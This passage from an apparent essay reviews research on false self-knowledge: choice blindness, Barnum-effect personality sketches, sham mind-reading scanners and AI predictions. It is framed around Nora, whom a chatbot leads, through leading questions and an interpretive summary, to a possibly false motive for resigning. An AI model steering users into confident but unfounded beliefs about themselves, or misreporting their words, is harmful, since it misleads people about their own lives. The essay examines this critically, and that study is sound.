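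The next step is to compare the fitted weights with the reported ones. Here is an invented example with four attributes and two reports that Nora might give.

| Attribute | Fitted weight | Report 1 | Report 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Kitchen | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Natural light | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Quiet street | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Correlation with fitted weights | | 0.87 | -0.37 |
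| Average error | | 0.10 | 0.30 |

In report 1, Nora overrates the kitchen but gets the general pattern right. In report 2, she believes she chose mainly for the kitchen. If she is confident of that, it is false self-knowledge about a motive, and her choices are the evidence against it. The average error is also needed because a correlation ignores scale. If every weight she reported were half the fitted weight, the correlation would still be 1.

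The participants' reports were mostly like report 1. Each observer in the table below saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights accurately. The participants had no such bonus.

| | Homes, same choices for all | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
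| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Observers' average correlation | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| Participants who reported all their shortcuts correctly (chance: 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Participants therefore passed Nisbett and Wilson's test, because they knew something about their choices that an informed outsider couldn't infer. Morris and colleagues think this knowledge plausibly came from introspection. Participants could instead have relied on another kind of private knowledge, such as "I'm the sort of person who would hate a small home." But people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, which counts against that explanation.

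The accuracy surprised specialists too. The researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher value.

Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the participants' scores on questionnaires about self-reflection and insight was reliably related to it. A direct test of confidence would have asked people to rate how sure they were of each weight they reported. Still, the result suggests that Nora's feeling that she knows herself well is poor evidence that she is right about her reasons for resigning.

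The conditions in these experiments favoured self-knowledge. A table listed every attribute, the choices were simple and repeated, and the researchers told people to notice how they were choosing and questioned them straight afterwards. Morris and colleagues say that influences may be harder to notice when nobody spells them out, and that people may not want to know what drives their social choices. Nisbett and Wilson had asked about influences that hardly anyone would consider a reason, such as where an item lay on a table. People could therefore know roughly how they weighed the things they considered and still be poor at detecting other influences.

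### Where a suggestion has most room

People's reports of their reasons deserve most trust when the choice was recent and simple and they knew which attributes they were comparing. If Nora chose a flat yesterday from a list of rents and floor areas, and says that rent mattered most, a chatbot has little reason to offer a deeper explanation. She can still be wrong about her reason, as experiments on choice blindness show.

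Her resignation is a much harder case. It happened three months before the conversation, and Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped with time, as people forget what was present and fill the gap with theory. They also thought that people look for causes as large as their effects. Insomniacs questioned by Storms and Nisbett blamed their poor sleep on stress or neurosis and overlooked causes like an overheated room. So a difficult father may seem a more plausible reason for leaving a career than a longer bus ride.

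Several causes may have contributed to Nora's resignation, but researchers can't estimate how much each one mattered from a single case. She won't discover a mistake through everyday experience either, because she can explain away events that don't fit her account. An insomniac who blames stress can explain a good night during a stressful week by saying that the stress was exhausting, and Nora could explain a calm month under a strict new manager just as easily.

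Emotion probably widens the gap, because what moved her may have been hard to put into words, like the appeal of the Monet. She may feel that "I was tired of the journey" doesn't explain much, while "I was protecting myself from judgment" sounds like an explanation, and the chatbot has already worded it for her.

Most of this is extrapolation, because the experiments used stockings, posters and lists of homes, which researchers chose because they can check people's answers. Nobody has measured how accurate people are about why they left a job or a partner, so Nora may know her reasons quite well.

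## Experiments that misreport people's own choices to them

In choice blindness experiments, researchers can catch an individual giving a false reason because they know what that person really chose. Nisbett and Wilson could show only that the reasons given by a group left out a cause.

### The swapped photographs

*Choice Blindness* (Johansson, 2006), a doctoral thesis from Lund University, includes the best-known of these experiments. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues first published it in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Each person made 15 choices, and on three of them the experimenter used a card trick.

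1. The experimenter held up two cards, each with a copy of the opposite face hidden behind it.
2. The participant pointed to the face they preferred.
3. The experimenter lowered the cards and slid the hidden one across the table, using a sleeve to cover the card the participant had pointed to.
4. The participant picked up the card, which showed the face they had rejected, and explained why they had chosen it.

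The researchers counted a swap as immediately noticed if the participant gave any sign that something had gone wrong. Afterwards they asked whether anything about the experiment had seemed odd, then explained the trick and invited anyone who said they had noticed it to pick out the swapped faces. They counted correct picks even from people who also picked wrong ones.

Of 354 swaps, participants noticed 46 (13%) at once and 26% on the most generous count. They noticed more when they had unlimited time to choose, but using less similar faces made no difference. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) reports a detection rate of 27.5% among another 80 people. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 participants noticed 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad ones.

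People expect to notice such a swap. Johansson also ran computer versions of the task, and 85% of the participants who had noticed nothing said they would have noticed one.

The explanations are the most relevant part for Nora. One man said he would rather have approached the woman on his card in a bar than the other one, and added, "I like earrings!" The face he had chosen had no earrings, so earrings can't have been his reason. About 13% of the explanations for unnoticed swaps cited something that only the rejected face had. Another 11% or so fitted only the original choice, as when someone looking at a solemn face said she had chosen it because the woman was smiling. Many of the rest, such as praise for a nice chin, could have applied to either face, so nobody can tell whether they were true.

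Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found them as emotional, detailed and confident as explanations of real choices. Johansson and colleagues also found very few differences when they compared the wording of a new set by computer. They suggest that people may construct many of their ordinary explanations the same way they construct explanations for choices they didn't make. That is possible, but an explanation drawn from memory can sound like one that isn't.

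The man's remark about earrings gives a false motive, and he would have had no reason to make it without the swap. It therefore seems to meet two of the five tests for false self-knowledge, falsity and causation. It is less clear whether he believed what he said, how sure he was, and whether he would have said the same a week later.

### Moral and political answers

In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tried the same idea on moral opinions, which matter more to most people than which of two strangers is more attractive. Participants rated how far they agreed with a series of statements on a paper survey that changed after they had filled it in. When they later read some of the statements aloud and explained their ratings, two of the statements had been reversed, while the ratings stayed the same. Someone who had agreed that a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal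 integrity now appeared to have agreed with the reverse.

Participants noticed about a third of the reversals at once when the statements were general principles, and nearly half when they concerned current issues. 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals. Participants who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals than the others. People were more likely to notice a reversal if they had agreed or disagreed strongly with the statement, but they still missed 31% of reversals when their original answer was at either end of the scale.

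Hall's group then turned to political surveys and reported in 2013 that reversing people's answers could shift how they intended to vote. The researchers revealed the trick soon afterwards and showed people their original answers, so these studies couldn't establish whether anyone would have kept the new opinion.

### How long the change lasts

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, delayed that explanation by a week. They asked 140 people on a Swedish campus to rate 12 political proposals on a tablet, using a scale from 0% (completely disagree) to 100% (completely agree). An experimenter then went through four of the answers with each person. The tablet had moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale. Participants could correct any answer by pressing a button, and they corrected 48% of the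 altered ones. They rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later and after about a week.

| Answers that had changed sides | A few minutes later | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the participant accepted it | 73% | 41% |
| Altered, and the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% |

The 41% probably overstates the effect of the alteration. Participants had been less confident of the answers they accepted (56 out of 100 on average) than of those they corrected (70), and weakly held opinions may drift across the middle more easily anyway. Comparing all the altered answers with the unaltered ones is fairer, because the tablet chose at random which to alter. Roughly 26% of the altered answers had changed sides after a week, compared with 12% of the unaltered ones. On average, altered answers had moved about 13 points further towards the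 false side than unaltered ones after a few minutes, and about 5 points further after a week. So a single false report did shift political opinions, but most of the shift wore off within a week.

Explaining an answer seemed to strengthen the effect. Half the participants only confirmed the answers they were shown, while the other half also gave reasons. Among people who accepted an alteration, those who gave reasons moved about 10 points further. This result fits older research that Strandberg and colleagues cite, in which people who argued for a prediction came to believe it more than people who didn't. The result also supports the third step in Nora's case, where she searches for reasons and memories that fit the chatbot's suggestion.

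But the comparison leaves out everyone who corrected the tablet, and people who gave reasons did so slightly more often (53% of altered answers versus 44%). Across all the altered answers, the two groups didn't differ significantly. Asking for reasons may therefore help some people spot a mistake and deepen it for others. A second experiment with 232 people replicated the main results. People who did better on a short test of analytical thinking corrected more alterations, but people who were more involved in politics didn't.

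The evidence on faces is mixed. Johansson and colleagues reported in 2014 that people became more likely to choose a face after being told they had chosen it before. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, also found that preferences shifted within seconds of a swap. According to Strandberg and colleagues, however, the shift had disappeared a week later.

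A swap can also change what people remember choosing. Johansson describes three computer experiments, each with 20 people, that gave a surprise memory test after the last choice. With abstract patterns, people correctly remembered 86% of their ordinary choices but only 61% of those that had been swapped. With faces, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. In the third experiment, participants rated each face for attractiveness while it was still on the screen. They later remembered 92% of their ordinary choices correctly, but only 33% of those where they had missed the swap. The rating probably made them look more closely at the wrong face, and it gave them a judgment of their own to remember.

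Psychologists call a similar effect in witnesses *memory blindness*. In a 2016 study by Cochran and colleagues, people watched a slideshow of a crime and reported what they remembered. They mostly failed to notice when an experimenter altered their reports, and their memories later shifted towards the altered version. Nora's situation is closer to this than to choosing between faces, because she too is trying to remember a past event and may reread an account of it that she takes to be her own.

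### Swapped opinions of AI replies

Only one of these experiments involved AI. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited 50 people online and asked each of them to pick the better reply in 20 pairs of chatbot replies, much as people do when developers collect the judgments that can make a model sycophantic. On half the trials, the next page showed the reply they had picked and asked them to justify their choice. For four of the 20 pairs, it instead showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice. Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%.

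One pair of replies explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant chose the reply about how the planet Venus, which shines in the morning sky, came to be associated with the Devil. The next page showed the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and as the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised it for "specific and accurate information" and cited the part about Lucifer's brightness.

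Only 21% of the justifications drew on the swapped reply, while 34.5% still matched the reply the participant had originally chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to match to either. Wu takes the 34.5% as a sign that people had some memory of their real choice without realising that anything was wrong. They may also have skimmed the second page and written about the reply they remembered. Language models sorted the justifications into these categories, and Wu says that all the initial classifications were checked by hand.

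The experiment has only limited bearing on Nora. Its participants were judging unfamiliar text they had little reason to care about, whereas she is asking about her own life. The misreports also came from an ordinary web page, not a chatbot. A chatbot could make a similar mistake in a summary, for instance by telling Nora that she had named her manager as the main problem when she had only mentioned him first. Unlike Wu's participants, she could scroll up and check, but there is no experiment on how often people do.

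### Noticing without saying so

Some people who seem blind to a swap may have noticed it and kept quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 41 people who chose between colour photographs on a computer. The researchers swapped eight of each person's 30 choices, showing the wrong photograph for five seconds before asking for an explanation.

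Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. After learning about the trick, they looked at a sheet of all the pairs and picked out 84% of the swapped ones, with few false alarms. Ten people had reported no swaps during the experiment, but they identified about as many on the sheet as everyone else. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the photograph in front of them anyway. If so, these eight complied without internalising anything.

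The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen in surprise. The pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary choices, even when participants did not report the swap. A smaller experiment with black-and-white faces likewise found that people had noticed swaps without reporting them.

Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence of silent detection. It is strong evidence for their own experiments, which had many swaps and gave participants plenty of time to look, but weaker evidence of how often silent detection happened in the earlier experiments. Participants who missed a swap at the time might also have worked it out later, when they saw both photographs again on the sheet and realised which one they preferred. That can't explain the pupil measurements, but pupils might widen at something a person hasn't consciously noticed. Even so, the original 13% is better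 read as the share of swaps that people mentioned than as the share they noticed.

Politeness and trust also matter. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues found that participants were more likely to report a mismatch when given hints that the experimenter was unreliable. The participants may have felt freer to point out a mistake or started looking for one. People who think a chatbot keeps careful records might be less likely to do either.

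Participants noticing the false feedback but keeping quiet, or accepting it out of politeness, doesn't fully explain the results. People miss some false feedback even when the experimenter has told them to look for it. Strandberg's participants also had little reason to be polite when they filled in a paper survey a week later, though a few may have wanted to seem consistent.

Another objection is that the experiments work only when people hardly have a preference. Several of Grassi's participants said the two photographs were so alike that they had more or less picked one at random. Strandberg and colleagues found that people were most likely to correct an answer when it was both extreme and confidently held. This limits what the experiments show, since nobody would expect a chatbot to persuade Nora that she still works at the insurance firm. But she opened the conversation because she had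 no firm idea why she had left, so she is more like someone choosing between two similar photographs than someone defending a conviction.

### Wrong about the choice, or changed by it

Philosophers disagree about what people get wrong when they defend a choice they never made. Suppose Nora views two flats and tells the estate agent that she prefers the one with the balcony. The agent mixes them up and writes that he is glad she preferred the one by the park. She doesn't notice the mistake and tells a friend that she likes the park flat because it is quiet.

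On the *choice-error* reading, Nora still prefers the balcony and is mistaken about her own preference. On the *choice-change* reading, the agent's message has made her prefer the park. She is right about what she wants now, and her only mistake is not noticing that she wanted something else yesterday. If Nora could choose again without being reminded of the message, we would expect her to go back to the balcony on the first reading and to take the park on the second.

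The political experiments point to choice change in some people, because their new answers persisted after they were no longer shown the false ones. Much of the shift faded within a week, which suggests the change was often shallow. Choice error is a better explanation when people only misremember which option they picked. Both could happen in the same experiment, and a person's explanation at the time usually won't show which one occurred.

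The distinction matters for what Nora wants now, but hardly for her past reasons. If she says "I chose the park flat because it was quiet", she is wrong either way, because she chose the other flat.

### An interview that helped people notice swaps

If people still have some memory of their original choice, careful questioning might bring it back. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the card trick with 30 French students (*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, 2013). They swapped three of each student's choices and added an elicitation interview for one of them. For the other two, the experimenter handed over the wrong face and asked why the student had chosen it, as Johansson had done.

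The interview lasted between 17 and 45 minutes and went roughly as follows.

1. The interviewer gave the card back face down and asked the student to return to the moment of choosing, for example by imagining hearing the question "which of the two faces do you prefer?" again.
2. The interviewer asked where the student now saw the two faces and how large they seemed, until the student appeared to be reliving the moment. Slower speech and a gaze that drifted into empty space were taken as signs of this.
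3. The student described what had happened in order, prompted by questions that suggested no content, such as "What happens after this?"
4. When the student began to justify the choice or talk in generalities, the interviewer led them back to the moment itself. The interviewer never asked "why".
5. They went over the same few seconds several times in finer detail, and the student repeatedly pictured the faces again.
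6. The student turned the card over and said whether anything else came to mind.

One student, Rodolphe, chose in two seconds and then talked about the choice for over 17 minutes. He recalled the contrast between black hair and pale skin, his gaze moving down from the hair to the jaw, and wondering whether the light on the face came from the sun or a lamp. Another student, Gaelle, was not interviewed about one of her swapped choices. She looked at the face she had not chosen and said that its eyes had attracted her. The whole exchange took 36 seconds.

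| When students noticed the swap | With the interview (25 swaps) | With the usual question (48 swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| On seeing the card | 8 (32%) | 5 (10%) |
| At the end, naming the right face straight away | 9 (36%) | 4 (8%) |
| At the end, but less clearly | 3 (12%) | 7 (15%) |
| Not at all | 5 (20%) | 32 (67%) |

Students noticed 80% of the swaps with the interview and 33% without it, although those interviewed had waited much longer to see the card. But the 80% includes swaps that students mentioned only when the experimenter questioned them at the end of the session. Even after the interview, most students did not object when they turned over the wrong face.

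The study was also small, and the paper gives slightly different trial counts in different places. The interviewer knew which cards had been swapped and could have given hints without meaning to. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that the interviewers avoided any suggestion about the faces and that others can check this in the recordings, but recordings of speech wouldn't capture every glance or pause.

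It is also unclear which part of the interview helped. The researchers credit the repeated requests to picture the faces again, but a long chat about the faces might have worked as well. They compared the interview only with a question that took about a minute or less to answer. A fairer test would have given other students an equally long conversation full of "why" questions.

The students had their interview before they saw the false card, so it may have protected their memory from the later error. The experiment didn't test whether an interview can undo a false belief that someone has already accepted and explained. The closest equivalent for Nora would be to hear the chatbot's interpretation only after describing the day she wrote her resignation letter. Even then, she would be recalling something from three months ago, while the students were recalling a choice they had made moments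 earlier.

Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that the students' descriptions of how they chose were reliable too. The result doesn't establish this, because someone can remember a face accurately and still be wrong about what drew them to it. Students who had compared particular features, and kept a mental picture of one face while looking at the other, were most likely to notice a swap. Those who missed it after the interview had chosen by how each face made them feel. Nora's decision to resign may have been more like theirs, since she can't name a moment when she weighed her manager against her commute.

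## Experiments in which tests and machines tell people who they are

A chatbot is more likely to interpret what people did than to misreport it. For example, one told Nora that she had been protecting herself from judgment. In the experiments closest to this, researchers give people false feedback about their attitudes, personality or mood and present it as the finding of a test or a machine.

### A sham scanner and attitudes to charity

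In *Emulating future neurotechnology using magic*, Olson, Cyr and colleagues (2023) convinced 59 people that a machine could read their minds. The machine was a sham that used stage magic techniques, and it appeared to infer people's preferences, detect their errors and reveal their deep-seated attitudes. It then gave each person a randomly assigned result, positive or negative, that supposedly showed their brain's attitude to charity.

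Around 80% of participants in both groups came up with reasons for the result. Their stated attitudes to charity shifted towards the result, but their donations did not change.

The two groups received opposite results and explained them about equally often. The same person may have real memories of crossing the road to avoid a fundraiser and of sponsoring a colleague's run. She may recall the first if told that her brain dislikes charity, and the second if told the reverse. Nora's memory of rewriting an email four times could have been just as easy to find and just as uninformative.

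Ali, Lifshitz and Raz (2014), in *Empirical neuroenchantment*, used a trick to build this kind of trust in an earlier sham scanner, made from discarded medical parts and the dome of an old salon hair dryer. They asked 58 students to think of a two-digit number, a three-digit number, a colour and a country, write them down and pocket the note. An experimenter secretly obtained the answers with a magician's technique, and a computer displayed them at the end of the "scan". Of the students, 76% believed in the machine. After seeing their answers on the screen, the students also thought it more likely that the machine could work out more complex thoughts.

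Twenty-six of these students were taking a course on brain imaging taught by Amir Raz, one of the researchers. Raz had repeatedly told them that such mind-reading was impossible, tested them on it, and talked about his past as a magician who performed mind-reading tricks. About 65% of them still believed the scanner could read minds.

Jay Olson gets people to believe something false by combining many small deceptions. In *The illusory trip*, an interview in The Microdose mainly about his study in which people took a fake psychedelic, he compares these deceptions to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a thick enough stack has none that go all the way through. The deceptions in that study included lab coats, institutional logos and a security guard at the door.

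Ali and colleagues concede that believing in the scanner may not have been an error of reasoning. People often have to defer to specialists, and these students had apparently watched the machine get four private facts right, so trusting it was fairly sensible even though the evidence was fake. Chatbot users can misplace their trust in a similar way without anyone deceiving them. If a chatbot has corrected Nora's spreadsheet and explained her tax return, she has good reason to trust it with spreadsheets and tax. But that is weak evidence that it can tell why she resigned, and she can't check its answer the way she can check a sum.

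### Why the donations matter

Donations in Olson's experiment may have stayed the same for several reasons. Some participants may have only said they agreed with the machine, because it was impressive and the people who ran it were present. Others may have sincerely changed their opinion, but not by enough to change what they gave. Donations also depend on the cause and on how much cash people have, and a small effect would be easy to miss with 59 participants.

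The experiment provides strong evidence of causation because the feedback was random. It provides weaker evidence that the feedback was false, since a random result will sometimes be right, and weaker evidence still that people meant what they said about themselves. Donations didn't change, which doesn't prove that nobody internalised the feedback. But it does mean that a change in how people describe themselves soon after an authority has told them what to think is poor evidence that they will act differently. Nora gives up nothing by telling her friend that she can't bear being judged. Turning down a well-paid job because the manager checks everyone's work would be more convincing evidence that she believes it.

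### Descriptions that fit almost everyone

The *Barnum effect* is people's tendency to accept vague, general statements as descriptions of their own personality. Psychologists named it after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, who aimed to have a little something for everybody.

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Forer gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about their interests and ambitions. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, most of them from a news-stand astrology book. On average, the students rated the sketch about 4.3 out of 5 for how well it revealed their personality.

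The students also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain, and accepted about ten of the 13 on average. All but one agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves, while only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were pretty unrealistic. The most critical student accepted five statements and gave the sketch 2 out of 5, but still gave the questionnaire 4 out of 5 as a test of personality.

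Students today respond in much the same way. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect*, Gonthier and Thomassin (2024) gave a fake online test to 2,269 psychology undergraduates before their first course on psychological measurement. Of these students, 85% rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it as future psychologists.

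Forer's main point was that a client's agreement can't validate a test if the statements are true of everyone. The odds formula used earlier for Nora's chatbot shows why. A perfect test would always print something true. A worthless test that always printed "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" would have been right for 38 of the 39 students, or 97%, by their own account. The ratio is 1 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03, so a student who recognised herself should have trusted the test hardly any more than before. If the test had correctly told her that she was left-handed, the ratio would have been about 10, because a worthless test that always printed this would be right for only about one person in ten.

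In *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, a review of the research, Dickson and Kelly (1985) reject the claim, often made, that the Barnum effect proves people will believe anything about themselves. People accept many of the statements because the statements are true. Forer's students were right to think that they sometimes doubted their decisions, but they wrongly credited the test with discovering this.

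People judge specific claims about themselves less well than this defence might suggest, although the evidence is mixed. Dickson and Kelly cite one study in which people could usually tell true specific feedback from false. Greene and colleagues gave students their real personality profile and an inverted one, in which every high score had become low. Final-year and graduate students reliably picked out their own. Second-year students did so in only one of two experiments, and they recognised their intellectual strengths more easily than their personal characteristics. Harris and Greene found that students rated a Barnum description as more accurate than their real test results, though they recognised that it was less specific to them.

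Most studies found that people rate a general description as more accurate when it is labelled "for you", and that they prefer flattering descriptions to unflattering ones. The reviewed experiments found no reliable difference between feedback from a computer and from a person, but the computer's feedback was a printed description, not a conversation.

A false description can also change how people describe themselves. Delaney and Woodyard gave people astrological profiles that described them as high or low in dominance and liking for change. Those told they were high in these traits then rated themselves higher on a personality questionnaire. Dickson and Kelly point out that it is unclear whether anyone's behaviour changed. The charity experiment has the same weakness.

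Nora's case combines a vague truth with a specific claim. "You dislike being judged" is true of nearly everyone, and she would be right to accept it. "You resigned because you dislike being judged" gives a cause for one event and could be false. She may check only the first statement, find that it fits, and accept the second as well.

People already use chatbots for fortune-telling. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026), which draws on interviews and social media posts, found that users connected vague predictions to their own experiences and read ambiguous ones as practical guidance. Their confidence in beliefs they already held shifted by 9.53 points on average, and the readings had a modest influence on their decisions. The readings seem to have strengthened existing beliefs rather than implanted new ones.

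### False readings of mood and symptoms

In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) asked 12 people to write about recent events that had affected them emotionally. A gauge on the page supposedly showed an algorithm's assessment of how positive or negative the writing was, but it moved at random whenever someone typed a word of more than four characters. Participants' median rating of its accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate".

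Several people tested the gauge and were impressed. One typed "father" and "trust", saw it rise both times, and decided that the algorithm rated family and trust as positive. Another excused its mistakes by saying, "I did not give it enough to work with." A third thought the gauge rated the text too negatively, but mentioned having had an emotionally challenging week. Springer and colleagues took this as a sign that some people thought the algorithm could detect how they really felt, beyond what they had written.

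This was a small pilot, and the researchers changed the system after each of the first four participants. People can also rate a gauge as fairly accurate without changing their minds about their own mood. *On Being Told How We Feel* (Hollis et al., 2018) examined whether such readings change what people think they feel. Its 64 participants saw readings of skin conductance, which rises with sweating, labeled as a measure of being "alert and engaged", labeled as a measure of being "stressed", or without either label. The labels significantly influenced what people thought they had felt. Some participants overrode their own judgment because they believed the system had privileged information about their emotions.

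Skin conductance can rise with excitement or stress, so the researchers could attach either label to a real measurement. A chatbot does something similar when it takes accurate details from Nora's account and says they show a fear of judgment.

It is hard to tell whether the people in this experiment ended up with false beliefs, because someone who reads that she is stressed may start to feel stressed, which would make her belief true.

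The same difficulty arises with symptoms. Harald Merckelbach and colleagues had students rate their own symptoms, secretly raised some of the ratings, and then asked the students about them. Many didn't notice the changes, and those students tended to rate the same symptoms as worse afterwards. *Noncredible Complaints and Symptom Validity in Patients With Chronic Pain* cites Merckelbach's group for the view that people don't always over-report symptoms deliberately. They may be misinformed, inattentive to the questions, or prone to negative feelings.

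However, people who don't notice that a rating has been altered can still remember the original. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* describes an experiment in which researchers altered people's sympathy ratings and later asked them to recall the originals. The vast majority gave answers consistent with their original rating, and those who had missed the alteration did as well as those who had noticed it, although answers shifted slightly toward the false ratings. Someone who accepts a chatbot's version of how she felt may therefore still remember her own if asked.

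### Advertisements as labels

Feedback can affect people even when no one states it. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) studied advertisements that companies target at people based on their online behavior. A person who knows why she is seeing such an advertisement can treat it as a judgment about her.

Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes one of the four studies. After ten minutes of browsing, 188 students saw the same advertisement for an invented restaurant that served "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the advertisement was based on their browsing, told others that it was based on details such as age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation. Students in the browsing group were the most likely to say that the advertisement implied they had sophisticated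 tastes in food. They were also more interested in buying a discount coupon for the restaurant.

In another study, people who believed that their browsing had prompted an advertisement for a "green" product came to see themselves as more environmentally conscious. They were then more likely to donate to an environmental cause. In the sham scanner study, by contrast, donations stayed the same.

One possible reason is that the advertisements worked only when they were plausible. Those for outdoor products had no effect on people with no interest in outdoor activities, and Summers and colleagues found that a label worked only if it fitted a person's earlier behaviour at least moderately well. The scanner's result was random, so it would often have clashed with a person's habits. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, so comparing them only suggests this explanation.

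If plausibility is what matters, a chatbot is well placed to change how people see themselves, because it builds its interpretations from what they have just told it. This requirement also limits the harm, because a label that has to fit someone's past behaviour will often be partly true. A student who clicks on restaurant reviews may well care more about food than she had realised.

### Predictions of what people will do

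In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), Lee, Amores and colleagues asked 238 people to complete sham astrology and personality assessments and play a simulated investment game. Each person then read invented predictions about their own investing, attributed to AI, astrology and personality psychology. Half the participants received only positive predictions, and the other half received only negative ones.

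The researchers estimated from their model that women with a bachelor's degree, their reference group, rated the validity of a positive AI prediction at 5.1 out of 7. Astrology scored 0.66 lower, and personality psychology scored about the same as AI. People who believed the AI predictions also tended to believe the other two kinds and to believe in the paranormal. More analytical thinking made no significant difference.

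Lee and colleagues conclude that people generally found the predictions convincing, but their ratings depended heavily on whether a prediction was positive. Negative predictions scored 1.19 points lower for validity, which puts the reference group at about 3.9, just below the midpoint of the scale. People may have been judging how much they liked a prediction as well as how likely it was. Nobody received a genuine prediction, so the experiment can't show whether people would have found an accurate one more believable.

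These participants only rated predictions. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) measured choices in four studies with 1,305 people. Three of the studies involved real money, and their basic task went as follows.

1. Box A always held $1, and box B held either $3 or nothing.
2. The participant could take both boxes or only box B.
3. Before the choice, an AI system had supposedly predicted it. If it had predicted "only B", box B held $3. If it had predicted "both", box B was empty.
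4. The participant chose without knowing the prediction, and nothing they did could change what was in the boxes.

Taking both boxes pays $1 more, whatever box B holds. But a person who thinks the AI knows her well may reason that if she takes only B, the AI will have foreseen this and the $3 will be there. No AI made predictions in either study. In the first, 41% took only box B when an AI had supposedly predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel had supposedly filled the box. In the second, between 42% and 45% took only box B with the supposed AI, compared with 15% with the random mechanism.

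This reasoning pays only if the AI is accurate enough. If it is right with probability *p*, then a person who treats her choice as a clue to the prediction should expect:

only B: 3*p*
both boxes: 1 + 3(1 − *p*)

Taking only B is better when *p* is above two-thirds. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, which gives an expected payoff of $1.86 for B alone and $2.14 for both. Even by this reasoning, the average participant didn't trust the AI enough to justify giving up the dollar, although some will have trusted it more. The people who took only B didn't trust its accuracy significantly more than those who took both.

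The effect also persisted in the last study, where one group played five rounds and saw each time that the AI had predicted "both". In the final round, 31% of this group still took only box B, about twice the share in the random condition of the earlier study.

This experiment shows that people can change their behaviour because they believe a machine understands them, which the sham scanner experiment did not show. But it doesn't show that anyone's view of themselves changed. People could take only box B because they thought the AI was clever, without coming to believe anything new, true or false, about their own character. The effect also isn't specific to AI, since predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by AI when the researchers used imaginary everyday situations, such as a job interview.

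### The feeling of sudden understanding

Nora accepted the chatbot's interpretation partly because it felt right. Psychologists use the term *false insight* for a wrong idea that comes with the feeling of sudden understanding that often accompanies a correct one. Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues have shown that this feeling can also make an unrelated claim seem truer. They gave people factual statements with one word scrambled. People who solved the anagram rated the statement as truer, even if it was false, and the effect was strongest when the solution came with an "aha". They seem to have taken some of the satisfaction of finding the right word as a sign that the statement was true.

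In studies of puzzle solving, answers that come with an "aha" are usually correct, so the feeling is some evidence that an answer is right. But people can check a puzzle answer straight away and learn how far to trust the feeling, whereas they rarely find out whether an insight into their own motives was right.

A leading question may encourage this sort of mistake. The question "Could leaving have been a way to stop being judged?" lets Nora draw the conclusion herself, and finding the email that fits is a small success, like solving an anagram. This is a guess, because the experiments used general facts and not people's explanations of their own lives. If it is right, people should believe a motive more firmly when a chatbot leads them to it than when the chatbot states it outright.

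### When the feedback is accurate

Most of these experiments gave people feedback that was invented, random or true of everyone, so any acceptance of it can look like gullibility. Outside the laboratory, an AI system's description of a person may be right. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial language models, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, score people's "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, from their own words. The words came from spontaneous streams of thought in one sample and daily video diaries in the other.

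The models' scores matched people's self-ratings about as well as, or better than, established benchmarks such as ratings by other people. Averaging the scores from all seven models gave the closest match. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes. Someone can reasonably take such a description seriously, and if it surprises her, she may have learned something about herself.

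This study still measured accuracy mainly against what people said about themselves. If a man wrongly thinks he is easy-going and writes accordingly, a model that rates him as easy-going will count as accurate. The predictions of behaviour and mental health are better evidence, because they test more than whether the model's ratings match people's own.

Accuracy protects people only if they accept true feedback more readily than false feedback. I doubt they do, because Harris and Greene's students rated a Barnum description above their real results. Springer and colleagues describe an earlier study of KnowMe, a program that inferred people's personalities from their social media posts. Users hesitated to correct its descriptions even when they disagreed, and one said, "At the end of the day, that's who the system says I am."

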